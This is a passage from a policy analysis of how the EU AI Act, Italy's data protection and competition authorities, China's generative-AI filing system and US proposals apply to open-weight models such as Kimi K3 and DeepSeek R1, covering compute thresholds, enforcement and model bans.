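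By the same formula, training a model with 32 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes 6.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. If the model has a suitable licence, the Act requires its developer only to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Models of this size run on a gaming graphics card, so the Act places the fewest obligations on the developers whose models people can most easily use in private. The Commission can still designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

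### When the developer excludes Europe

A developer could try to avoid these duties by refusing European users. The guidelines cover the case where a developer first offers its model outside the Union and another company builds the model into a system that it sells or puts into service in the Union. The developer normally still counts as the provider. But if the developer has excluded the Union market in a "clear and unequivocal way", the other company becomes the provider instead.

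K3's licence grants rights to "any person", so it contains no such exclusion. If a later Moonshot model's licence did, the Hamburg firm would take on the obligations in Articles 53 to 55 by putting its ranking system into service. It would have to summarise training data it had never seen and assess the model's systemic risks without inside knowledge of how it was trained. The firm could pay to test the model, but it could hardly reconstruct Moonshot's data.

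The rule moves responsibility to a company that the authorities can find, as use-based law generally tries to do. But that company is also the party that knows least, contrary to Shavell's first test. The rule would effectively ban business use in the EU, because few companies could comply. Perhaps that is acceptable, since otherwise any developer could supply Europe while falsely claiming not to. The rule does little about private downloads, however. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) notes that Meta chose not to release certain models in the EU, but Europeans could still get them through Ollama, a program for downloading and running open models.

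### The one-third rule

The Hamburg firm also fine-tuned the model. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an article by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Act does not settle who is responsible for a model after someone modifies it. The Commission treats the modifier as a provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

The table applies the rule to K3, again assuming 36 trillion training tokens. The token counts for the two fine-tunes are invented. The last column converts operations into hours of work for one NVIDIA H100 processor, at the speed and the 50% utilisation that the guidelines use in their examples. (K3 would not fit on one such processor, so the hours only measure the amount of work.)

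| Training run | Tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3 itself | 36 trillion | 2.2 × 10^25 | 12.6 million |
| The threshold, one third of K3 | 12 trillion | 7.5 × 10^24 | 4.2 million |
| The Hamburg firm's fine-tune on old applications | 300 million | 1.9 × 10^20 | About 105 |
| A fine-tune that removes the model's refusals | 5 million | 3.1 × 10^18 | Under 2 |

The firm would need to do 40,000 times as much training to become the provider of the model. If it didn't know and couldn't estimate K3's training computation, the guidelines would set the threshold at a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, almost 18,000 times what the firm used. The firm remains the provider of its ranking system, because that role depends on the system's purpose and not on computation.

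The rule is sensible for a firm like this. Without it, thousands of businesses that adapt a model to their own paperwork would have to write documentation for the AI Office, which would learn very little from it. Even a modifier above the threshold only has to document its own changes and data, though a modifier of a model with systemic risk must also meet the obligations in Article 55.

The person who removes K3's refusals uses 2.4 million times less computation than the rule requires, but may increase the model's danger to the public more than any recruiter could. Computation is a fair measure of how much a model has learned, but it poorly reflects how much harm a fine-tune makes possible, because the model already had the harmful knowledge and the fine-tune only made it available on request.

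The guidelines leave a little room for a stricter reading. In principle, a modifier becomes a provider when it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an "indicative criterion". The European Commission could argue that removing safeguards changes the systemic risk, even if it took little compute. That argument would be awkward, because the Commission tells developers in its published answers that they become providers only in exceptional cases, specifically above a third.

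The guidelines also suggest that the Commission holds the original developer, Moonshot, responsible instead of the modifier. The Commission's stated reason for imposing duties on large-scale modifiers is that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a change affects systemic risk. Removing refusals takes little compute and is common, so a developer can foresee it. On this reasoning, Moonshot ought to assess, before publication, what K3 can do without its safeguards. That duty would be useful if Moonshot complied, but the modifier would still have no duty under the model rules.

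Other rules apply according to what the modifier does next:

- Someone who builds the altered model into a product for hiring, lending or another listed purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system.
- A company that offers it as a chatbot or image generator has to meet the transparency rules, and may not offer it for a practice that Article 5 bans. From this month those practices include making fake nude images of real people.
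- Someone who knowingly helps another person commit a crime can be guilty of aiding it under ordinary criminal law.
- The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They exclude free software supplied outside a commercial activity.

A hobbyist who uploads the altered weights anonymously, with no particular recipient in mind, fits none of these descriptions well. The Act's definition of making a model available requires a commercial activity, and a hobby isn't one. Prosecutors would have to identify the person and then show that they intended to help with an offence.

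### Private users and open-source systems

Suppose that one of the Hamburg recruiters runs a smaller Chinese model on a gaming computer at home. Under Article 2(10), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2*, the Act "does not apply to obligations of deployers who are natural persons" and who use AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity". The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes these private users.

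Whether use is personal or professional depends on the activity, not on the place or equipment. If the recruiter ranks real applicants on the home computer, that is professional use, and the employer's duties apply. If the recruiter writes stories, checks a tax return or asks how to pick a lock, the Act imposes no duties to keep logs, label images or inform anyone. Other laws, including criminal law, still apply. Someone who sells a system made at home can also become its provider, because the personal-use exemption covers only deployers' obligations.

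There are good reasons for this exemption besides the difficulty of enforcing a stricter rule. Inspecting private computers for missing documentation would be absurd, and most of what people do with a model at home is harmless. But the exemption also means the EU's main law on AI does little, by design, to restrict private local use.

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems "released under free and open-source licences", unless they reach the market or go into service as high-risk systems or fall under Article 5 or 50. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exception surprisingly limited. If the Munich company published its ranking tool free of charge with all the code, the tool would still be high-risk, and the company would still have to meet every provider duty once the tool was on the market. A free chatbot would not be exempt either, because it falls under Article 50. The exemption mostly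 covers software such as an open-source program that sorts holiday photographs, on which the Act imposes hardly any duties anyway.

The exception in Article 2(12) also applies only to AI systems. Publishing a model's weights comes under the separate exemption in Articles 53 and 54, so a developer cannot use Article 2(12) to avoid the duties for systemic risk.

### The first four months of enforcement

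Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information under Article 91, evaluate models under Article 92 and order measures under Article 93, up to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Fines under Article 101 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for when these discussions are not enough.

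The AI Office's power to evaluate models is unusually easy to use on open weights. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can demand access to a model through an API or other technical means, including its source code, and fine a provider that refuses. It can download K3's weights, so it could measure the model's abilities, and how easily its refusals can be removed, without Moonshot's help. It would still depend on Moonshot for information about training data and computation.

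The first formal step came on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes letters titled "Simple request for information", with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, mostly about safety and copyright, and that these are a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for staying silent.

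The Commission has not named the developers that received letters, so it is not publicly known whether any are Chinese. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) places the recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, but the Asian ones could be Chinese, Korean or Japanese. The selection criteria are a better clue. Euractiv reports that the copyright questions went to developers that had published no training summary or had not answered informal enquiries.

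Several Chinese developers matched that description. On 7 August the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, though it may have overlooked one because even existing summaries are, it says, hard to find. It mentions that Moonshot's K3 should interest the AI Office, and lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei as other Chinese companies with recent releases. A missing summary is the easiest breach of the Act to detect, because the document is supposed to be public. At least one of these companies has very likely received a letter.

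MiniMax had met at least one duty by August, although the lab judged most of the summaries it read, from all countries, too vague to be of much use. There is no public sign that Moonshot or the others have complied, though a company could have replied to the Commission in confidence since then. More of the visible follow-up has involved American companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents. It also covers an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare, for example about their computation. Such checks matter a great deal for the 10^25 threshold, which relies initially on the developer's own estimate.

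Cerqueira Da Costa doubts that Chinese developers will ever have to care about the Act. The EU has nothing to seize from a company without European offices, assets or revenue. The precedent is Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that has refused to pay about €100 million in fines from five European regulators. The comparison is strongest for a developer that only gives weights away. Moonshot also sells subscriptions and API access, so the Commission could threaten its European sales, though the threat is weak if those sales are small. A company that hopes to sell to European businesses also has some reason to look respectable.

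### What a recall would reach

On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman publicly mentioned the Commission's strongest power, saying that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This is a serious threat for a closed model, because the provider can switch it off for European customers within a day.

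An order to recall K3 would go to Moonshot, which could only partly carry it out. Moonshot could stop serving the model to Europeans, take the files off its Hugging Face page and ask people to delete their copies. It could not control the copy on the server in Hamburg or any copies that people outside the Union re-uploaded.

The order would still matter to the two German companies. Cloud hosts and large customers tend to avoid a product that a regulator has declared dangerous, so the Munich company would find its tool hard to sell. National authorities can also act against the systems themselves, by ordering a provider in Germany to correct, withdraw or recall one that endangers people's health, safety or rights. Such an order works because the Hamburg firm controls its own server and would be held responsible for leaving it on, but the recruiter's copy at home would keep running.

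## Italy's order against DeepSeek and China's rules for public chatbots

In January 2025, well before the AI Act's duties for developers began, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. China regulates public chatbots through a filing system. Both regimes apply to services that companies run, and neither restricts the weights of DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download.

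### Three days in January

DeepSeek's chatbot had been available to Italians on its website since November 2023. It became famous in January 2025, when the company launched an app worldwide and released R1, a model that works through problems step by step and rivalled OpenAI's best. D'Ottavio, a lawyer, writes in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* that the consumer organisation Altroconsumo then complained to the Garante. On 28 January, the Garante gave the two companies behind the service 20 days to say what personal data they collected, why, on what legal basis and whether they stored it in China.

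The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). They had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and they argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, did not apply to them. When officials checked on 30 January, the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still opened and existing users could log in. New registrations were difficult only because of what the site called large-scale malicious attacks.

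The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was offering a service to people in Italy, which is enough under Article 3(2)(a) for the GDPR to apply to a company outside the Union. The conclusion is a little less obvious than the order suggests, because under the GDPR's recitals, a website is not aimed at Europeans merely because they can open it. But DeepSeek's denial is hard to believe, because it had offered its app in the Italian app stores until that week.

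The Garante found that the companies had failed to cooperate and had appointed no representative in the EU. Their privacy policy was available only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of the data. The companies stored the data in China, which the Garante treated as a breach of the security rules in Article 32. It used its power under Article 58(2)(f) to impose a "definitive" limitation on processing with immediate effect, although its investigation had only just begun. Disobeying such an order can lead to fines and, under Italian law, a criminal penalty.

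### A block without the power to block

The Garante sent its order to two companies in China, and only they could carry it out, although its press release announced that the authority "blocks DeepSeek". Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the website still worked, as did the app for anyone who had already installed it. The Garante had written to an association of internet providers, whose members do not include the largest ones, to point out the offence. No Italian law entitled it to ask them to block the site, so it did not. Special laws make providers block illegal betting sites and pirated football, but there was no equivalent for privacy, and the providers did nothing. The Garante told the newspaper that without such a power "it becomes impossible to enforce our measures".

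In April 2025, Italy's competition authority, AGCM, opened a case against DeepSeek for not properly warning users that chatbots make things up. Another Italian authority had already ordered the service to stop handling Italians' data. This time the company cooperated. It attended a hearing and offered to show permanent warnings in Italian, as well as Italian terms of use for visitors with Italian internet addresses. AGCM (2025) noted that this would be the first national version of the site anywhere in the world. On 10 December, during the case, AGCM officials typed the Italian for "Hi, how are you?" into the supposedly blocked service and got an answer. That month AGCM made the company's promises binding, with fines of up to €10 million for breaking them. The warnings were in place by April 2026, according to AGCM (2026).

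The communications authority AGCOM might have more power over internet services. In *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), it reserved the right to act and classified DeepSeek as an intermediary under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, because the chatbot can search the web and summarise what it finds. AGCM disagreed, pointing out that DeepSeek searches only if the user switches that function on, and that writing a poem or solving an equation doesn't involve searching. AGCOM seems to have taken no public action since. The Garante's annual report, *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), lists the DeepSeek order first among its main interventions, but the report's press summary gives no result of the investigation.

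DeepSeek responded differently to AGCM and the Garante partly because AGCM asked for less. AGCM wanted some banners and a translation, while the Garante objected to where the company kept its data and how it used them. Other factors also matter, because DeepSeek made larger changes in South Korea. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), a study of the regulatory response, the company withdrew its app there in February 2025 at the request of the privacy regulator, which had found that it was sending users' prompts to another Chinese company without their consent. DeepSeek stopped those transfers, let users refuse to have their prompts used for training, and added an age check. The app returned on 28 April. The study attributes DeepSeek's cooperation partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement and partly to the company's interest in the market.

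DeepSeek also made some concessions in Europe. It added a European section to its privacy policy in February 2025, and in May it appointed a representative in Vienna after pressure from the Greek authority. The Italian order was still in force a year after the Garante issued it. By contrast, the Garante lifted its 2023 ban on ChatGPT within weeks, after OpenAI made changes.

### Berlin's notices to the app stores

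Berlin's data protection commissioner tried to get around the problem by going to Apple and Google, which have European subsidiaries and a great deal to lose. On 6 May 2025, she had asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June she reported the app to both companies as illegal content under Article 16 of the DSA (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

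Article 16 lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content. The platform must review the notice and decide what to do, but it doesn't have to agree. Apple and Google did not remove the app, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later*.

They had some legal reason to hesitate. The commissioner relied on Article 46(1) of the GDPR, which requires safeguards for transfers of personal data to countries, such as China, whose data protection the EU has not formally found adequate. But the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, has advised that these transfer rules do not apply when a foreign company collects data directly from users in the EU. *DeepSeek One Year Later* therefore describes Berlin's argument as weak and the Garante's use of the security rules as more precise. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects more broadly that such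 notices make app stores judge complicated privacy disputes, and that an app could be "illegal" in one member state and acceptable in another.

A binding order to the app stores would have avoided the first refusal and taken little effort to enforce. But people could still have used the website and any copies of the app already on their phones.

### The same model on an Italian server

When someone in Italy uses DeepSeek's own chatbot, their question goes to the company's servers along with information about their device and location. DeepSeek decides how long to keep this data and whether to train on it. Under the GDPR, this makes DeepSeek the controller, the party responsible for the data.

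Suppose an insurer in Turin downloads R1 and runs it on a server in Milan. datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* notes that the model and its code are free to use and modify. Users' questions stay on that server, and DeepSeek receives no data. The insurer is now the data controller, and most of the Garante's complaints either no longer apply or become the insurer's responsibility.

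| Complaint in the Italian order | DeepSeek's own chatbot | R1 on the insurer's server |
|---|---|---|
| Data stored in China | Applies | Disappears, as the data stay in Milan |
| No representative in the EU | Applied until May 2025 | Disappears, as the insurer is in Italy |
| Inadequate privacy notice and legal basis | Applied in January 2025; DeepSeek has since revised its policy | The insurer must provide its own |
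| Failure to answer the authority | Little the Garante can do | The Garante can inspect the insurer and fine it |

The order does not cover the insurer, because it concerns only processing that DeepSeek does as part of its service. The Garante would also have little basis for a new order against the insurer if the company looked after its customers' data properly. But the Garante had also asked whether DeepSeek trained its models on personal data scraped from the web. If R1 can reproduce such data, the insurer may be processing them too, however it handles its customers' questions.

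Running the model locally mostly solves the privacy problem. *DeepSeek One Year Later* recounts that India's technology minister proposed this in early 2025, saying that India could host DeepSeek's open model on its own servers after security checks. But data protection law has little to do with the model's abilities. A model that helps write scam messages is just as useful to a fraudster whether it runs on a server in Milan or in China. The GDPR does not apply at all when a person runs the model at home for purely personal purposes.

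Luxembourg's authority came closest to addressing the model files themselves. It advised people not to install DeepSeek's model on their computer systems but didn't forbid it.

### Blocking a service and blocking a file

If the Italian parliament had given the Garante the power it wanted, internet providers could have refused to connect their customers to DeepSeek's website. Some people would have got around the block with a VPN, which routes traffic through another country. But a chatbot on a company's server needs a connection for each question, so an authority can still reduce use even if it starts blocking late or blocks imperfectly.

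A user has to download a model's weights only once, and can then run the model without a connection. If a block stopped 95% of attempts at random, someone trying to use a blocked chatbot would get through one time in twenty, which would put off most customers. Someone who tried 20 times to download a blocked model would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^20), and would then have it for good. Real attempts are not random, since a person who finds a working VPN will get through every time. This makes blocking the file even less effective by comparison, because a person needs the VPN for only one evening to download the model, but needs it permanently to keep using the chatbot.

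Blocking can still delay downloads and discourage people with little interest in the model. It would also affect businesses that want to obey the law, but a government can reach them more easily by regulating how they use the model.

### China's filing system

China has the blocking power that the Garante lacked, and it supervises chatbots much more closely than Italy does. Seven agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, according to AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

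The provider of such a service is responsible for its output as a producer of online content. It must keep out material that Chinese law prohibits, including obscenity, ethnic hatred and calls to overturn the socialist system. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who use the service to break the law, and keep records.

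Under Article 17, services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" need a security assessment, and their providers must file their algorithms with the state. The phrase is vague, but a general chatbot that talks to millions of people is an obvious candidate. The system has grown quickly:

| Cumulative total | End of 2025 | 31 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services filed nationally | 748 | 1,245 |
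| Applications registered locally | 435 | 955 |

The first column comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the second from the latest notice by China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The figures show that many companies take part, but not how many services operate without filing or how thoroughly officials check each service.

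Article 20 lets the internet regulator have other agencies take "technical measures" against services from abroad that do not meet Chinese requirements. Foreign companies can also enter through the filing system. A headline on a Chinese business news page, Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), reports that Apple's AI service completed filing for tablets and laptops in November 2026.

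#### Internal use

The Measures do not apply to companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A bank in Shanghai could download Kimi K3 and let its staff draft reports with it without filing anything under these rules. It could even use the model to sort job applications, which in the EU will bring the AI Act's strictest duties for systems. The European rules focus more on decisions that affect people's lives than the Chinese ones, which mainly cover what the public can read and see. The bank must still obey other Chinese laws, including the one on personal information.

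Private users are outside the Measures for the same reason, as long as they don't offer a service to others. Under a separate set of rules, anyone who publishes AI-generated content online has had to label it since September 2025, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' articles. This duty also covers a picture generated on a home computer, but only once somebody posts it.

#### Building on someone else's weights

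Under China's rules, a business that offers a public chatbot is a provider even if another company trained the model. Article 22 defines providers by what they offer, and Article 7 requires them to use foundation models "that have lawful sources". The paperwork required depends on the model and how the business uses it.

If an application directly calls a model that has completed national filing, through an API or otherwise, its operator registers with the local internet authority. The operator must then display the model's name and its filing or registration number in the product. Inspectors can easily check for the number, and an app without one is either exempt or in breach. The EU similarly gives the Munich software company duties of its own, although Moonshot built the model.

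The position is less clear for a business that downloads weights, fine-tunes them and runs the resulting model itself. The business probably needs its own filing, because the altered model may no longer behave like the one the authorities assessed. A chatbot built on foreign weights that nobody has filed in China presumably needs one too. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, older rules on synthetic content, from January 2023, can require filings from companies that supply the technology as well as from those that offer the service.

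A service may still have to be filed if its model runs on the user's own device. Three of the 133 services that completed national filing in September and October 2026 run on mobile phones. The requirement depends on whether a company supplies the service to the public, and no company does so when a person downloads weights and sets them up alone.

### Why Beijing leaves the weights alone

China's government is very concerned with political content, yet it lets Chinese companies publish models that anyone can alter. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing could certainly stop these releases but has so far judged the risks acceptable. Open models bring Chinese companies attention and customers abroad and put pressure on American competitors' prices.

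Webster doubts that dissidents with private models worry the authorities much. The most capable models need expensive hardware, and developers train some political restrictions into the weights, but smaller models run on a gaming card and fine-tuning can remove refusals. A stronger reason is that a dissident who writes a thousand pamphlets at home still has to distribute them, and the platforms that reach many Chinese readers verify their users' identities and monitor what they post. Beijing can tolerate a private model because it controls how the model's output reaches an audience. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests, which don't require an audience, could more plausibly end that tolerance.

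| | Italy's order | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Two DeepSeek companies | Everyone who offers generative AI to the mainland public |
| How a breach comes to light | A complaint, a public privacy policy and a look at the website | Filing, inspections, complaints and missing numbers in apps |
| Cost of enforcement | Low to issue the order, but no practical way to compel obedience | Continuous work for officials and companies, with 357 filings and registrations in two months |
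| What it achieved | Possibly some of DeepSeek's later changes to its privacy policy | A large register of identifiable providers, which the state can order to correct or suspend a service |
| What it left untouched | The website, installed apps and all downloaded weights | Internal use, private local use and the release of weights |

DeepSeek removed its Italian app before the order, so the Garante's questions may have had more effect than its ban. *DeepSeek One Year Later* credits regulators with keeping the service's market share low in the West, while downloads worldwide rose by 960% in nine months. But it is hard to separate the effects of regulation and strong American competitors, especially as the website stayed accessible even in Italy.

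Other countries could copy parts of the Chinese system. With a register of public chatbots, a regulator would know whom to contact, and a court-supervised power to block websites would have solved most of the Garante's problem with DeepSeek. Neither measure would do much about someone who runs R1 at home. China limits what such a person can do with the output by monitoring the whole internet, and few democracies would accept that much surveillance to regulate AI.

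## American proposals to stop businesses using Chinese open models

American officials have spent almost two years looking for ways to keep Chinese AI models out of American companies. In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI at work, and others argued that the government could effectively ban an open model fairly simply by forbidding companies to use or host it, even though individuals could still download the files.

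Whether that is right depends on what "effectively" means. Kimi K3 is so large that most of its users are companies or customers of companies. Large companies have lawyers and auditors, and would lose a lot by breaking the law. A ban would therefore probably remove K3 from most American products, but some people in the country would ignore it and keep using the model, including those most likely to do harm.

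### MacCarthy's case for outlawing dangerous models

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls a ban on open models as a class "a terrible idea". MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the government to assess highly capable models, open or closed, and to outlaw those that fail, because otherwise failing would have no consequences.

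Critics reply that testing an open model is pointless when users can remove its safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. The answer is weak because the developer of a closed model can shut down the account of anyone who removes its safeguards. It would be better to test open models with their safeguards removed and fail those that are dangerous in that state.

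Critics also say that a ban would stop only people who obey the law. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who expects that American companies and researchers would lose access while bad actors abroad downloaded the weights. MacCarthy compares this to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He replies that governments still ban guns, copyright infringement and child pornography, knowing that some people will break the law. He adds that anyone who wants a banned model must download it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on the servers of a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. American law can reach all of them. The model would still be available underground, but ordinary companies wouldn't look for it there.

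Copyright is a closer comparison than guns, because seizing a gun reduces the number in circulation, while a deleted file can be replaced from any other copy. Decades of copyright enforcement haven't stopped people from downloading films at home, but airlines and broadcasters pay for the films they show. A ban on business use could plausibly work the same way, with high compliance among companies and much less among individuals. MacCarthy also overstates how much the platforms control. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that copies of the weights also circulate through torrents, which pass files directly between users.

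MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach hosts and users abroad. He therefore proposes cooperating with China on narrow, technical risks. To gain leverage, he would make compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the American market.

### What each measure forbids

MacCarthy would ban a model for being dangerous, whereas the measures that the US government has adopted or considered depend mainly on where the developer is based, so they would not restrict an equally dangerous American open model. The administration's safety framework would not restrict one either. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework relies on developers volunteering closed models for review before release, and that it explicitly does not restrict open models after release.

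| Measure | What it forbids | Who is bound | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act | AI from DeepSeek and its parent company in defence work | The Pentagon and its contractors | In force |
| Entity List | Exports to a listed company without a licence | Anyone subject to American export rules | Zhipu listed; DeepSeek approved for listing but not listed |
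| Commerce Department's supply-chain powers | Dealings in foreign technology that the department finds too risky | The foreign supplier and its American partners | Used against Kaspersky; draft rules on Chinese models shelved |
| Executive order on hosting | Hosting a Chinese model without guaranteeing its security and accepting liability | American hosting companies | Shelved |
| Senator Hawley's bill | Importing Chinese AI | Everyone, including private individuals | Not law |
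| Disclosure plan | Using Chinese models without saying so publicly | American companies | Under discussion |

#### Government devices and purchasing

Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025. Congress followed with a rule for the military in the annual law that authorises defence spending. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (in AGORA) gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to order AI removed from the Pentagon's systems if it was developed by DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer, or a firm that High Flyer funds or owns at least a fifth of. Contractors may not use such AI when carrying out a Pentagon contract. The Secretary can grant waivers, for instance for research, security testing or "mission critical functions".

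The ban automatically covers only AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer. For other companies based in China, such as Moonshot and Alibaba, the Secretary only has to consider issuing guidance, and contractors are bound only if he issues it. Two law firm publications, WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) and Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), wrongly describe the ban as covering AI from any company based in China.

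The section also leaves contractors free to use DeepSeek in work for other customers. Congress was much stricter with the Chinese telecoms manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. Lawfare recounts that a 2018 law barred federal agencies from contracting with companies that relied on Huawei or ZTE equipment, which pushed American telecoms carriers to abandon it. Similar wording for AI would make a company choose between Chinese models and federal contracts. That would come close to Mollick's ban without Congress regulating private business directly.

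Freshfields expects the Pentagon to make contractors certify that they comply. A false certification could lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets an employee sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. This reward is useful because employees know which model their company runs and inspectors usually don't.

#### The Entity List

American officials often mention the Entity List as a way to shut out Chinese models, although it restricts exports to listed firms, not downloads from them. The Biden administration added Zhipu, a Beijing developer that now calls itself Z.ai, in January 2025, according to Malay Mail (2025). Eighteen months later the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was running Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2 in production, according to Tom's Hardware, and NVIDIA was distributing a compressed version. A source quoted in Axios' *The secret Trump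 administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) expected that listing more Chinese labs would "effectively cut off U.S. access". Listing more labs might deter some companies, but Zhipu's case suggests that it would not stop downloads.

An interagency committee approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025, along with more than 100 other companies. The administration then held off listing them to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent revived the threat after K3's launch in July 2026, writing that sanctions and listings would be "on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers. They dropped these ideas for the time being after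 protests from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

The cloud proposal would have affected K3 more than most Chinese models because Moonshot's licence requires large sellers of access to make a separate agreement with the company. If American law forbade that agreement, these sellers would have to stop selling access or infringe Moonshot's copyright. The licence for DeepSeek's R1 has no such condition, so a cloud company can host the model without dealing with DeepSeek.

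#### The Commerce Department and the Kaspersky precedent

A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department prohibit dealings in information technology from countries the United States regards as adversaries. In June 2024 the department used this power against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Kaspersky had to stop new sales in July and updates at the end of September. Customers who kept the software faced no penalty.

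Banning the supplier was enough in that case, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, and only Kaspersky could provide them. Downloaded copies of K3 do not need updates from Moonshot to remain useful. To get the same result, the Commerce Department would have to forbid hosting or using the model, whereas it did not forbid Kaspersky's customers from using the software. It might also face a legal challenge based on the exemption for informational materials, as it did over TikTok in 2020.

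The department's draft rules against Chinese open models circulated within the government in the summer of 2025. Axios reports that officials blocked them because they feared the rules would hurt innovation. The same officials stopped a planned warning from the National Security Agency and an executive order on hosting. The order would have let American companies host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for breaches. This would have imposed a form of Shavell's vicarious liability on companies that can pay and that know which models they offer. But no host can honestly guarantee that a model contains no hidden flaw, so for cautious companies the order would have amounted to a ban.

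#### Senator Hawley's bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced the broadest proposal in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's app became famous. The bill would prohibit importing AI technology developed in China and apply the penalties in export control law, which include up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Downloading weights from a Chinese developer plausibly counts as importing, so the bill could cover a student running a model on a gaming graphics card as well as a bank using one.

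Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027. If it became law, its long prison sentences would probably deter companies much more than private users, who are hard to catch.

#### The disclosure plan

The newest and mildest proposal would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It would apply to companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed the plan, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report from November. Officials hope that publicity will discourage companies from using the models, without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support or would lead to a formal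 rule.

Such notices might resemble Airbnb's reply to Reuters. The company said it relies "overwhelmingly" on American models and runs a limited number of Chinese ones through American service providers, which keep its data separate. Customers who read that might not mind much. Under the plan, the government would at least learn which companies use Chinese models, and a company that wanted to hide this would have to lie in public instead of keeping quiet.

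The US government might also have to post a notice. Reuters reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help visitors search proposed regulations.

### Finding a disguised model

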